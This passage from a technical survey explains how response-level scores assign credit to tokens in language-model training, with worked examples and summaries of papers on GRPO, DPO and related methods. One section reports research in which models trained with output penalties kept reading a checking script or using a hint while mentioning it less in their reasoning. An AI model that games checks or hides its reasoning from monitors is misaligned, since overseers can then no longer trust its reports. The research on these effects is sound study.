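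Another option is to divide a response's score among its tokens in proportion to the reward model's attention weights, which control how strongly the model draws on each earlier token. Li and colleagues include this method, called attention-based credit, as a comparison. It gives all the tokens in a response credit of the same sign, so a response with a positive score cannot contain a token with negative credit.

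Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. To calculate them for tokens, we remove or replace tokens, score the altered responses, and average what each token adds to the score over every order in which the tokens could be put back. The result can depend on the replacement token. Suppose "aa" earns one point, and replacing either a with b loses that point. Each a then receives half a point. If the replacement is another a, the response stays the same and both tokens receive 0.

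The table shows how these methods would divide the point for "aa". The reference model writes a and b equally often, and the reward models' outputs are invented.

| Method | Credit for the first a | Credit for the second a |
|---|---|---|
| Whole score on the last token | 0 | 1 |
| Log-ratios with β = 1 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Log-ratios with β = 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Score changes, if "a" alone scores 0.3 and the prompt 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
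| Attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Shapley values with b as the replacement | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Attention weights and Shapley values also break the proof's rule that a token's reward depends only on the text so far. They divide up the score of one finished response at a time, so a token's credit can depend on the tokens after it. For example, the first a in "ab", which scores 0, gets no credit, but the first a in "aa" gets some, even though it is the same token in the same context.

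Some researchers assign rewards to longer segments instead of tokens. Once the total is fixed, a 400-token response has 399 rewards that can vary freely, but the same response divided into eight sentences has only seven. Fewer rewards are easier to estimate from other evidence, such as a person's marks on each sentence. The response scores still don't determine any of the seven, and the analyst also has to decide where each segment ends.

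### Conventions and testable assumptions

Most of what these methods add is convention. Response scores cannot show that β should be 1 rather than 0.05, that b is the right replacement, or that attention is the right measure of credit. Some related claims can be tested, such as the claim that the log-ratios predict a judge's choices between new pairs of responses. We can also test whether the reward model's score for "a" predicts the average final score when a certain model writes the rest, by sampling from that model. If it is equally likely to write a or b, the average is 0.5, so a prediction of 0.3 would be too low.

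Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) make such a choice explicitly in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. They use preferences to correct hand-written reward functions. When the function ranks two sequences of actions in the wrong order, the correction could raise the rewards in the better sequence or lower those in the worse one. They call the problem "generally underspecified" and prefer to lower rewards, arguing that hand-written functions usually fail by overvaluing some behavior. That premise can be checked in a particular application, and they relax the rule as they collect more preferences. They also ask people to compare whole sequences rather than segments, partly to avoid relying on the wrong model of how people judge.

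### When shared features give one answer

The proof lets each token have a separate reward in every context. A critic could object that this allows far too much variation, since an invented citation is presumably bad for much the same reason in thousands of responses and should have a similar reward in all of them. If token rewards depend on a few features that many responses share, the response scores can determine those rewards.

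Suppose each citation adds u points to a response and each hedge adds v, and nothing else matters.

| Response | Citations | Hedges | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Response A gives the equation 2u + v = 5. Response B has the same mix of tokens, so it gives the same equation. Response C adds u + 3v = 0, and the only solution is then u = 3 and v = −1. Without C, the analyst could lower u by 1, raise v by 2 and still match the scores of A and B, which is the same kind of freedom as potential shaping.

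In general, if there are k features, the score is

R = w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + … + w_k n_k

where each n is the total amount of a feature in the response and each w is its unknown weight. With preferences, the analyst looks at the differences in these totals between the two responses in each pair. The weights have a unique solution if the differences include k independent directions, so that no change in the weights leaves every difference in score as it was. This is called a rank condition. Two sentences that always appear together violate it.

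Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, describe this as the usual condition for a single reward that is linear in known features. They also study judges who have several objectives and can declare two options incomparable. Learning from these judges requires more varied comparisons. The data then determine the sum of the objectives, but if there are three or more, infinitely many versions of the separate objectives fit equally well. If a judge cares about accuracy, clarity and tone, the analyst could therefore recover the overall reward but be unable to separate the three.

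The rank condition also depends on having the right features. In the two-token language, for example, suppose first that every a has one reward and every b another, regardless of context. "bb" scores 0, so b must be worth 0, and "aa" scores 1, so a must be worth 0.5. Then "ab" should score 0.5, but it scores 0, so the assumption is false.

Two richer lists of features both satisfy the rank condition and match all four scores exactly, but they give opposite answers. The first list counts every a and, separately, every a that follows another a. The only weights that fit are 0 and 1, which assign the whole point to the second a. The second list records whether the response starts with a and whether a b follows an a. The only weights that fit are 1 and −1, which assign the point to the first a and subtract it if a b follows. The analyst's choice of list therefore determines c.

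### The constancy assumption in another form

Goodman's regression is a special case of this approach. The features are the number of numerical claims, n, and the number of other claims, m, and the score is the number of errors. The weights are the two error rates, now written a and b, so the score is n·a + m·b. Dividing by the number of claims gives the accounting identity, y = x·a + (1 − x)·b. The rank condition requires only that the numerical share, x, differ between responses.

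Using the same weights for every response assumes that a given kind of claim is equally likely to be wrong in each one. As with Goodman's regression, this only has to hold on average among responses with the same counts. That is the constancy assumption, stated for counts instead of shares. The analyst then recovers only an average reward for each kind of text, not the rewards of individual tokens.

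Anyone can check the rank condition by counting features in the text, but not the assumption that the weights are constant, which concerns the unknown rewards. The hedging responses satisfied the rank condition, yet Goodman's regression assigned the penalty to the wrong sentences. A unique solution can therefore still be wrong if the weights are not constant.

Preferences have one advantage over scores from many different questions. Both responses answer the same prompt, so anything about the prompt that shifts both scores equally cancels out. For example, if a hard question lowers every response's score by 3 points, the comparison is unaffected. The comparison can still mislead about hedging if, among attempts at the same question, the model hedges more in those with more mistakes, or if hedges help on some questions and hurt on others.

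Large neural networks do not have a short list of known features. Rafailov and colleagues prove that log-ratios can represent any token rewards, up to potential shaping, so a sufficiently flexible network does not usefully limit what the token rewards could be. Yet log-ratios singled out the errors in one of their examples. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and the position from entry level to management. The tokens with the errors stood out while the others kept similar values, probably because the network had learned from many other summaries what a false detail looks like. If so, the result depends on how well that learning generalizes to new text, which response scores alone do not guarantee.

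## Why can training work when token rewards are unknown?

Developers successfully train models on response scores, even though infinitely many sets of token rewards fit those scores. This works because training depends only on which changes to the policy would raise the average score, and those changes are the same for every set of token rewards that fits the scores.

### Rewards from earlier tokens average out

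A language model's probabilities depend on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Let J be the average score of the responses that the model writes to a prompt. The policy gradient, ∇J, is the direction of change in the parameters that raises J fastest. If response y has probability π(y) and score R(y), then J is the sum of π(y)·R(y) over all possible responses. Changing the parameters changes only the probabilities, so

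∇J = Σ R(y) · ∇π(y) = E[ R(y) · ∇log π(y) ]

The second step uses the rule ∇π = π · ∇log π, and E is the average over responses that the model writes. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, which gives

∇J = E[ R(y) · Σ ∇log π(t | s) ]

Here t is a token, s is the text before it, and the sum runs over the tokens in the response. The formula contains no token rewards, so developers can estimate the gradient by sampling responses and weighting every token by its response's total score.

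It may seem wrong to credit a token with rewards that came before it. But suppose we knew the token rewards, and let B be the sum of those earned before the current token. B is already fixed when the model chooses the token, so its average effect on the gradient is

Σ π(t | s) · B · ∇log π(t | s) = B · ∇ Σ π(t | s) = B · ∇1 = 0

where the sum now runs over all possible next tokens. Their probabilities always add up to 1, so making one more likely makes others less likely, and giving every option the same extra weight has no effect on average. Weighting a token by the total score is therefore as accurate on average as weighting it by only the rewards from that token onward. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased.

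The two-token language, in which "aa" scores 1 and every other response scores 0, gives a numerical example. Suppose the model has written a first a and is equally likely to write a or b next. For the parameter that makes a second a more likely, ∇log π is +0.5 if the model writes a and −0.5 if it writes b. The table shows these values multiplied by different weights. As before, c is the unknown reward for the first a, so the reward for the second token is 1 − c if it is a and −c if it is b.

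| Weight on the second token | Push from "aa" | Push from "ab" | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Its own reward, if c = 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Its own reward, if c = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Its own reward, if c = 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Its own reward, if c = 100 | −49.5 | 50 | 0.25 |

The average gradient is the same in every row because potential shaping never changes it. Training can therefore work even if we don't know c, but we can't infer anything about c from the fact that training worked.

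He, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, call their version of this result the Trajectory Policy Gradient Theorem. Many algorithms assign the whole score to the last token and zero to the others, which some researchers regard as a flaw to fix by estimating token rewards. Their derivation of the theorem starts from unknown true token rewards, adds the rewards earned before each token, and arrives at a gradient that needs only the score of the complete response. They conclude that common algorithms already have "the capability of token-level modeling", but by their definition this means only that the gradient estimate is unbiased, not that the algorithms estimate any token's reward.

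The theorem assumes that the response's score is the sum of the true token rewards, possibly discounted by position. Some set of token rewards always satisfies this, but those rewards may not reflect what the developer wants. If a checker passes wrong reasoning, the gradient estimate is unbiased for the checker's score, but it still reinforces the wrong reasoning.

### What the average weight measures

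In the biscuit problem, the checker failed a response with correct arithmetic because it ended with a baking temperature. Suppose the model gets the arithmetic right half the time and, independently, adds the temperature half the time. A typical group of eight responses then looks like this, after we subtract the group's average of 0.25 from each score.

| Responses | Arithmetic | Temperature at the end | Weight on every token |
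|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Right | No | +0.75 |
| 2 | Right | Yes | −0.25 |
| 2 | Wrong | No | −0.25 |
| 2 | Wrong | Yes | −0.25 |

Correct arithmetic gets a negative weight in two of the four responses that contain it, but its average weight over all four is +0.25, while the average for wrong arithmetic is −0.25. Correct arithmetic raises the chance of passing from 25% to 50%. This increase is its *advantage*, meaning how much a step raises the expected final score when the current policy writes the rest. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) likewise states that, in training on right and wrong answers, a step's advantage equals the change it makes in the probability of success.

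The average weight therefore helps answer one of the three questions about a part, which is what training should encourage, given this checker and this policy. It doesn't show which sentences are false. For example, the false sentence about pounds has an average weight of zero if it appears equally often in passing and failing responses.

### The price is noise

An unbiased estimate can still be very noisy. Suppose a response has 100 sentences, each independently has a 50% chance of being right, and the score is the number that are right. If we use the same ±0.5 as before and weight one sentence by the total score, the average push toward getting that sentence right is 0.25. But the push from a single response has a standard deviation of about 25, a hundred times the average, because the total depends mostly on the other 99 sentences.

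Subtracting the average score of 50 reduces the standard deviation to about 2.5. This doesn't change the average push, for the same reason that earlier rewards don't. We would still need to average about 100 responses to reduce the noise to the size of the signal, compared with about 10,000 without the subtraction. If a grader marked every sentence and we used each sentence's own mark minus its average, every response would give a push of exactly 0.25.

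More detailed rewards don't always reduce noise, as the row with c = 100 shows. The row with c = 0.5 has no noise because 0.5 is the average final score of responses that start with "a". He and colleagues derive a similar choice for the general case. They weight each token by its advantage, which is the average score of completions that keep the token minus the average score of completions that keep only the text before it.

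Group relative policy optimization instead subtracts the same average reward at every token in a response. He and colleagues expect this to be noisier on reasoning tasks, where some partial solutions are much more promising than others. Their algorithm, TRePO, samples extra completions at selected positions and interpolates between those positions, which takes more computation. They also list better reward models and more information about tokens as ways to improve training, so their paper's title overstates their argument.

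Common algorithms also depart from the exact gradient. Group relative policy optimization often divides the weights by the standard deviation of the group's scores. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* shows that its expected update for a prompt is then approximately

∇J / √(p(1 − p))

where p is the probability of a right answer. This multiplies the gradient by 2 if p is 50% and by about 10 if p is 1%. The direction for each prompt stays the same, but training gives more weight to prompts that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. Many algorithms also reuse responses from a slightly older version of the model and limit the size of each update, so the guarantee holds only approximately.

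### Learning from stored responses

The policy gradient uses new responses from the model being trained. A developer who has only old responses and their scores could instead estimate step rewards and use them to evaluate a new policy. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that this can work even though the scores don't determine the step rewards.

Their method chooses, from a list of candidate reward functions, the one whose step rewards add up most closely to the observed totals, as measured by squared error. The list must include the true reward function. Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every new policy:

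error in the policy's estimated value ≤ K · H^(3/2) · √( C · ln(M/δ) / n )

A policy's value is its average total reward. K is a constant, H is the number of steps, M is the number of candidate reward functions, and n is the number of scored responses. Quadrupling n halves the bound.

C measures how well the old data cover the new policy's steps. It is the largest ratio, across all situations and steps, of how often the new policy takes a step to how often the old policy took it in the same situation. If the new policy takes a step 50% of the time in some situation and the old policy took it 1% of the time, C is at least 50.

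The theorem limits the error in the policy's value but not in any step reward. Suppose a task has two possible first steps that lead to the same situation, and then two possible second steps.

| Step | True reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| First step A | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| First step B | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Second step C | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Second step D | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Every fitted reward is wrong by 0.1. But the totals for AC, AD, BC and BD are 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9 under both sets of rewards, so the fitted rewards give every policy its correct value. Because either second step can follow either first step, an error in a first-step reward must be offset by an equal and opposite error in both second-step rewards. Jia and colleagues use a general version of this argument to show that errors that cancel in the old data also nearly cancel under the new policy.

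The developer can also use shared situations to predict combinations missing from the data. Even if no stored response contains BD, the total for BD must be 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.9. This is why C can be far smaller than the corresponding ratio for complete sequences. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options each, the old policy chose at random, and the new policy always takes the first option. If the situation at each step doesn't depend on earlier choices, C is 2, while the ratio for the complete sequence is 2²⁰, or about a million.

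This advantage disappears for text if each situation is the full prefix. The last step and its prefix make up the complete response, so C includes the ratio for complete responses and is also about a million in the example. In the small task, D after A and D after B would be different steps with separate rewards, so we could not work out the total for BD from the other three. This follows from the definitions but isn't part of Theorem 1. Jia and colleagues make the same observation about direct preference optimization on tokens.

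The bound is only an upper limit, so a large C doesn't prove that learning from stored text will fail. A reward model may still generalize through features that many responses share, but Theorem 1 gives little assurance of this when C is in the millions.

### When the total hides the useful signal

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that collects new data as it goes. If a single fixed collection of steps could cover all the policies under consideration reasonably well, their algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best one after roughly

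C · d · H³ / ε²

attempts, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here C measures the best possible coverage and d measures the complexity of the candidate functions. This is within a factor of about H of a comparable result for a learner that sees every step's reward.

The paper's algorithm estimates step rewards and the best policy together. Estimating the rewards first can leave the learner stuck, as in one of the paper's examples, which has two candidate reward functions and a real choice only at the last step.

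| Reward function | First step | Last step, option 1 | Last step, option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| False | 0 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

If the learner has tried only option 2, both functions fit the observed total of 0.39 exactly. A learner that picks the false one will keep choosing option 2 because option 1 seems worse, so it will never observe the total of 0.40 that would show that the function is wrong. The error in how the reward is divided between steps therefore leads to the wrong choice every time, although it did no harm to policy values when the data covered every step.

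Chen and colleagues also construct a two-step problem in which feedback on each step is exponentially better than feedback on the total. The learner must find a secret direction in a space with d dimensions. It first picks a direction from a long list, and the second situation records that choice, much as a text's prefix records earlier tokens. Let m be the match between the chosen direction and the secret one, where 1 is a perfect match. The average rewards are

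first step: (1 + m + bonus) / 3
second step: (1 − m) / 3

The bonus is 1/3 if the learner picks exactly the right direction and 0 otherwise. Because m cancels, the total is (2 + bonus) / 3. The average total is therefore 7/9 for the right direction and 2/3 for any other direction, no matter how close it is to the right one.

A learner that receives only total rewards has to search the list of possible directions almost blindly. With 100 dimensions, the construction allows about 640 million directions, and this number grows exponentially with the dimension d. A learner that receives a reward for each step can use the second step's reward to measure m for any direction it tries. It can then work out the secret direction from a modest number of varied attempts, which grows only as about d².

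This doesn't contradict the positive result, because no manageable collection of steps covers hundreds of millions of options. Chen and colleagues built the problem to be hard, and their result doesn't show that ordinary text has this structure. But a difficult proof can be a similar obstacle if the checker gives no credit for partial progress. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, all eight responses in a group will fail about 99% of the time. Their scores are then equal, so every token gets a weight of zero.

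Easier problems can help training work when token rewards are unknown. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a very small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. Starting from a given point, it must find the end of a chain of connected points, and it is rewarded only for the right endpoint. Following the chain one link at a time earns a nearly perfect score, but so does an inefficient method that mostly moves backward and eventually reaches the end. The reward alone therefore doesn't determine which method the model should use.

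Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training still leads to the efficient method if enough training examples are simple ones that start near the end of the chain. The trained model can then handle longer chains. If simple examples become too rare, training on long chains barely changes the model even after exponentially many steps. The proof assumes a one-layer network and makes other simplifications, but experiments with larger language models on mathematics problems supported the idea that simple examples are important.

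### Does rewarding right answers favor right reasoning?

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that it does. Let α be the probability of a right answer after correct reasoning and β the probability after flawed reasoning. If the model reasons correctly with probability p, its average score is pα + (1 − p)β. Subtracting this average from α and β gives the expected weights:

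correct reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β)
flawed reasoning: −p(α − β)

If α is 0.9, β is 0.3 and p is 0.2, these weights are +0.48 and −0.12. Dividing by the standard deviation changes their size but not their signs. With large enough groups, training therefore favors correct reasoning as long as α is greater than β. Wen and colleagues call this assumption logical coherence and acknowledge that it can fail if the model has learned a bias that happens to produce right answers.

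Another problem is that β is an average over many kinds of flawed reasoning, and training changes their mix. Suppose 20% of responses reason correctly and are right 90% of the time. Another 10% use an invalid shortcut that happens to be right 95% of the time on the training problems, and the remaining 70% contain other flaws and are right 20% of the time. In a simple model of training, each round multiplies the frequency of each kind by its success rate, then rescales the frequencies to add up to 100%.

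| Rounds of training | Correct reasoning | Shortcut | Other flawed reasoning | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% | 70% | 0.29 |
| 1 | 43% | 23% | 34% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 61% | 36% | 2% | 0.904 |
| 20 | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0.95 |
| 50 | 12% | 88% | 0% | 0.95 |

At first, α is far above β, and correct reasoning becomes three times as common. But training also favors the flawed reasoning that succeeds over the flawed reasoning that fails, so β rises. After three rounds, β exceeds α and correct reasoning starts to decline. Wen and colleagues expect β to fall during training, which would prevent this decline. For correct reasoning to dominate in the long run in this model, it must succeed more often than every kind of flawed reasoning, not just their average.

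### The evidence from trained models

Wen and colleagues tested their argument on the disputed question of whether this training teaches models anything new. Researchers often report pass@K, the probability that at least one of K attempts is correct. Trained models usually do better at K = 1, but the original models often catch up or overtake them when K is large. Some researchers concluded that training only makes existing solutions more frequent, while losing some rare ones.

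Wen and colleagues reply that a model given many attempts can easily reach a right answer through flawed reasoning. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), one of their tests, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. They therefore counted an attempt only if another language model also judged its reasoning correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model did better than the original on the 2024 and 2025 exams for every number of attempts up to 1,024. The benefit was less clear on two easier sets of problems, and there was no improvement on a set with many physics questions.

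Wen and colleagues also repeated the training and found that the share of right answers with correct reasoning rose from the start. But even when the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly, a substantial share of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. The judge was a small model that sometimes contradicted itself, so they ran it several times on each response and checked some difficult cases by hand. Their results are good evidence that training can improve reasoning on hard mathematics problems, but not that a right answer guarantees correct reasoning.

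*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) instead treats the decline in pass@K as a real loss on problems the original model rarely solves. In its simplified model, training can converge on a common wrong approach before sampling a rare correct one. This doesn't refute Wen and colleagues' theorem, because the theorem assumes groups large enough to give stable averages. Their stricter measure could be right for some problems and this account of lost solutions for others.

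Later work also casts doubt on how much reasoning improves when answers do. In *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025), training made the steps in solutions to school-level word problems fit together better, especially where the answer changed from wrong to right. But steps can fit together and still not form a valid solution. *FAPO* (2025) cites studies in which unreliable reasoning, such as guessing, produced as many as half of the right answers in some cases. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026), models failed to learn some problems, and the reasoning behind their occasional right answers to those problems remained poor throughout training.

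Another problem is that the answer may not depend on the written reasoning at all. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut a model's reasoning off at successive points, made the model answer immediately, and measured how much the probability of its final answer changed. They also tested whether a second model could work out the answer from the reasoning without seeing the question. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 tasks, mostly puzzles and algorithms. After training, the answer depended less on the reasoning in 19 tasks, and the second model was less able to work out the answer from the reasoning in 17. Both measures improved reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points.

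On the tasks where both measures ended up low, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well as training it to reason first. This limits the argument that rewarding right answers favors correct reasoning, because when the answer doesn't depend on the written reasoning, α equals β and correct reasoning has no advantage. The experiments used small models on tasks that they could often learn without writing out steps, so the results don't show that the same is true of larger models on difficult mathematics.

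Yu and colleagues improved both measures by adding information that the final answers didn't provide. On eight tasks where the reasoning had mattered little, they first trained the model on worked explanations from a stronger model. With 64 explanations, later training on answers alone made the reasoning more important to the answer and easier to follow. Adding either measure to the reward also worked and didn't lower accuracy.

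## What does response-level training do to parts that did not earn the verdict?

Training on response scores pushes every token in the right direction on average, but each update uses only a few responses, so some sound steps lose probability and some false ones gain it. Feedback on one part of a response can also change another part. This effect, called spillover, does not always disappear with more samples.

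### Four responses to one problem

Suppose the model writes four responses to the question about flour for 24 biscuits, and two are right. Before any rescaling, group relative policy optimization (GRPO) gives every token in the right responses a weight of +0.5 and every token in the wrong ones −0.5. The weights in a group always add up to zero, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out.

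All four responses start with the same sentence. Only one includes the false but harmless remark that 24 biscuits are three dozen.

| Response | Shared opening | False remark | Correct division, 250 ÷ 10 = 25 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right) | Yes | No | Yes | +0.5 |
| 2 (right) | Yes | Yes | Yes | +0.5 |
| 3 (wrong) | Yes | No | Yes | −0.5 |
| 4 (wrong) | Yes | No | No | −0.5 |
| Total weight | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | |

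Response 3 divides correctly but later makes a mistake, so the update penalizes its correct division. The upward pushes from Responses 1 and 2 outweigh this penalty. The pushes on the opening cancel. The false remark gets the same total push as the correct division because it happened to appear in a right response.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, describe what survives as a covariance. If Aᵢ is the weight of response i and mᵢ measures how strongly some token or pattern is present in it, then

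Σ Aᵢ·mᵢ = Σ Aᵢ·(mᵢ − average m)

because the weights add up to zero. A pattern gains only if it is more common in the higher-scoring responses. With enough samples, the reward for the remark about three dozen would average out, since the remark has no effect on the answer.

More samples don't help if a bad step, such as a guess, makes a right answer more likely. In *FAPO*, a separate language model judged that 20% to 40% of the right answers from three models contained flawed reasoning. *FAPO* also trained one model on final answers, and its accuracy rose but the flawed share stayed near 30%. Penalizing these flawed responses gave better results on competition problems, although progress was slower at first. Wen and colleagues found that the flawed share fell during training, so the trend may depend on the model, the problems or the judge.

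### When the pushes do not cancel

Training software often splits the sampled responses at random into smaller batches and updates the model after each one. If responses 1 and 2 are in the first batch and responses 3 and 4 are in the second, the opening gets a total weight of +1 in the first update and −1 in the second. But the first update changes the model, so the second doesn't exactly undo it.

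Cancellation also fails if developers train only on failures. In the example, the opening would then have a total weight of −1 and the correct division −0.5. *TTPO* (2026) applies GRPO only to responses that disagree with the majority answer. To limit false penalties, it penalizes only the half of the tokens that look most anomalous. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Groups in Critic-Free RLVR*, argue that one underlying function of sampling responses in groups is to prevent such penalties.

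Even a small adjustment for length can break the balance. A common form of GRPO divides each response's update by its number of tokens. If the two right responses have 100 tokens each and the two wrong ones have 200, each token of the opening gets

2 × 0.5/100 − 2 × 0.5/200 = +0.005

so training reinforces an opening that made no difference. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in an early version of *Design Conditions for Intra-Group Learning of Sequence-Level Rewards*, give a general condition for preventing such drift. The gradients on shared tokens must be interchangeable between responses, so that they can cancel.

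### How tokens move in real training

Cheng and colleagues measured each token's log-probability before and after a GRPO update. For nearly half of the tokens, it moved in the opposite direction to their response's weight. Right and wrong responses had similar proportions of tokens that became more likely. This pattern largely disappeared when the researchers trained only on right responses, which suggests it comes from interactions between right and wrong ones.

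For a small update, the change for token j is approximately

(η/N) · ( Aⱼ·‖gⱼ‖² + Σ Aₖ·⟨gⱼ, gₖ⟩ )

where η is the step size, N is the number of tokens in the batch and gⱼ is the gradient of the token's log-probability. The sum covers all the other tokens. Their influence depends on ⟨gⱼ, gₖ⟩, which measures how much their gradients overlap with that of token j.

In an approximation that uses only the model's last layer, the overlap between two occurrences of the same token is proportional to (1 − pⱼ)(1 − pₖ), where pⱼ and pₖ are the probabilities the model gave them. This factor is 0.49 if both probabilities are 0.3, but 0.0001 if both are 0.99. Interactions are therefore strongest between identical tokens that the model was unsure about.

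Cheng and colleagues also sampled completions with and without particular tokens to estimate how much each token raised the chance of success. Tokens that training had made more likely were more useful on average than those it had made less likely, in both right and wrong responses. But the reported difference was only in the thousandths, so the direction in which one token moved is weak evidence of its value. The difference shrank or reversed when nearly all the responses passed or nearly all failed.

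Two changes to the batches help preserve cancellation. One keeps all responses to a question in the same update, and the other balances right and wrong responses. Together they raised average accuracy on six mathematics tests from 37.8% to 45.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model that had collapsed under ordinary training. Two smaller models improved from 31.9% to 36.1% and from 49.1% to 50.8%.

Even when the pushes on a token cancel, they can leave noise. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) reports nearly complete cancellation on tokens such as "=" and "Answer:", which appear in almost every solution, although the individual pushes vary widely. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025), Deng, Ren and colleagues found that right responses sometimes became only slightly more likely during training, or even less likely. They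 attribute this to penalizing every token of a wrong response equally.

### Penalties on the output that change the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before a final output. Developers who want to monitor that reasoning for bad behavior may avoid penalizing the reasoning itself, because the model might learn to hide the behavior instead of stopping it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori et al., 2026) shows that a penalty on the final output alone can also change the reasoning.

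Let z be the reasoning, y the final output and P(y) the penalty. Using the policy gradient, we can write the penalty's effect on training as

−E[ P(y) · ∇log π(y | z) ] − E[ P(y) · ∇log π(z) ]

The first term makes penalized outputs less likely after the same reasoning. But the same parameters produce both the reasoning and the output, so a model that learns not to mention something in its output may also stop mentioning it in its reasoning. Drori and colleagues call this parametric spillover.

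The second term makes reasoning less likely if it tends to lead to penalized outputs, which is called conditional spillover. Suppose a model mentions a hint in 60% of its reasoning texts. Its output mentions the hint 80% of the time after such reasoning and 10% of the time otherwise. With a penalty of 1 per mention in the output, the average penalty is 0.52. Reasoning that mentions the hint gets an average weight of 0.52 − 0.8 = −0.28, while other reasoning gets 0.52 − 0.1 = +0.42. Rewards from before a token average out, but this penalty comes after the reasoning, so more samples would only make the estimates of these weights more precise.

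Drori and colleagues tested two remedies. "Mind & face" uses one model for the reasoning and another for the output, which prevents parametric spillover. Reward targeting removes the second term from the update. The table gives results averaged over ten runs per condition.

| Task | What the penalty targets in the output | Change in the reasoning | With both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit an answer that the model can find reliably only by reading the checking script | The word "verifier" or, in separate runs, any talk of reading the script | Fewer mentions of reading the script, though nearly all answers were correct | No spillover, and the reward stayed high |
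| Factor the derivative of a polynomial | The fully expanded derivative | The expanded derivative disappeared | Most of it returned, with the same reward |
| Answer a question using a hint | Mentioning the hint | Far fewer mentions, though the model still used the hint | Mentions returned to about the level without a penalty, but the reward fell close to zero |

The remedies therefore worked well in two of the three settings. For questions with hints, each remedy kept the reasoning informative on its own but reduced the reward. A model that earns almost no reward is weak evidence that developers can have both readable reasoning and good performance.

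In the first experiments, with a 4-billion-parameter model, penalizing the phrase "ground truth" in the output almost eliminated it from the reasoning without reducing task performance. When an AI judge instead penalized any talk of reading the checking script, the average pass rate was 82.6%, 11 points lower than without the penalty. One run four times as long reached 87%, and its reasoning rarely mentioned reading the script.

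In the polynomial task, the penalty targeted the expanded derivative and the model stopped writing it, so this result is not an example of hidden behavior. In the other two tasks, the model still used the script or the hint but mentioned it less. The model could succeed at those two tasks without writing down the missing information, so the results don't show that penalties on outputs can hide reasoning that a model needs to write out.

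### Preferred responses that become less likely

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model to widen the gap between the log-probabilities of a preferred and a rejected response, compared with a reference model. The preferred response can become less likely during training as long as the log-probability of the rejected one falls further. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a known problem with methods like DPO.

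If g₁ is the gradient of the preferred response's log-probability and g₂ that of the rejected one, a small DPO step changes the two log-probabilities in proportion to

preferred: ‖g₁‖² − ⟨g₁, g₂⟩
rejected: ⟨g₁, g₂⟩ − ‖g₂‖²

Suppose ‖g₁‖² is 4, ‖g₂‖² is 16 and the overlap ⟨g₁, g₂⟩ is 6. The changes are proportional to −2 and −10. With a step size of 0.05, the preferred response becomes about 10% less likely and the rejected one about 39% less likely. The gap has widened as intended, but both responses are now less likely. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) cites work that calls this dependence on overlapping gradients "gradient entanglement".

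The overlap can be large when two responses share most of their tokens, as in "The meeting is on Tuesday in the main hall" and "The meeting is on Thursday in the main hall". The words before the day have the same context in both, so their direct pushes cancel exactly. *TAB-PO* (2026) explains why this is a problem for structured data, where the shared tokens may include a correct label that the model is unsure about. DPO then gives no direct push to make that label more likely. The words after the day have slightly different contexts, so their pushes don't cancel exactly. Making "in the main hall" less likely after "Thursday" can also make it less likely after "Tuesday".

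Shared wording only partly explains the falling probabilities, because two responses can interfere with each other even if they use different words. Controlled experiments had linked the fall to small differences between paired responses. But *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) found that in more general settings, the number of edits between two responses did not predict the fall, while a measure of similarity between the model's internal states did.

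The fall can also begin late in training. In *ACPO* (2026), which studied a model that handles images and text, the implicit reward of preferred responses under DPO rose at first but declined markedly after step 1,000, while the reward of rejected responses fell too. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites many earlier papers on DPO's tendency to push the probabilities of both responses toward zero.

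### One error in a database query

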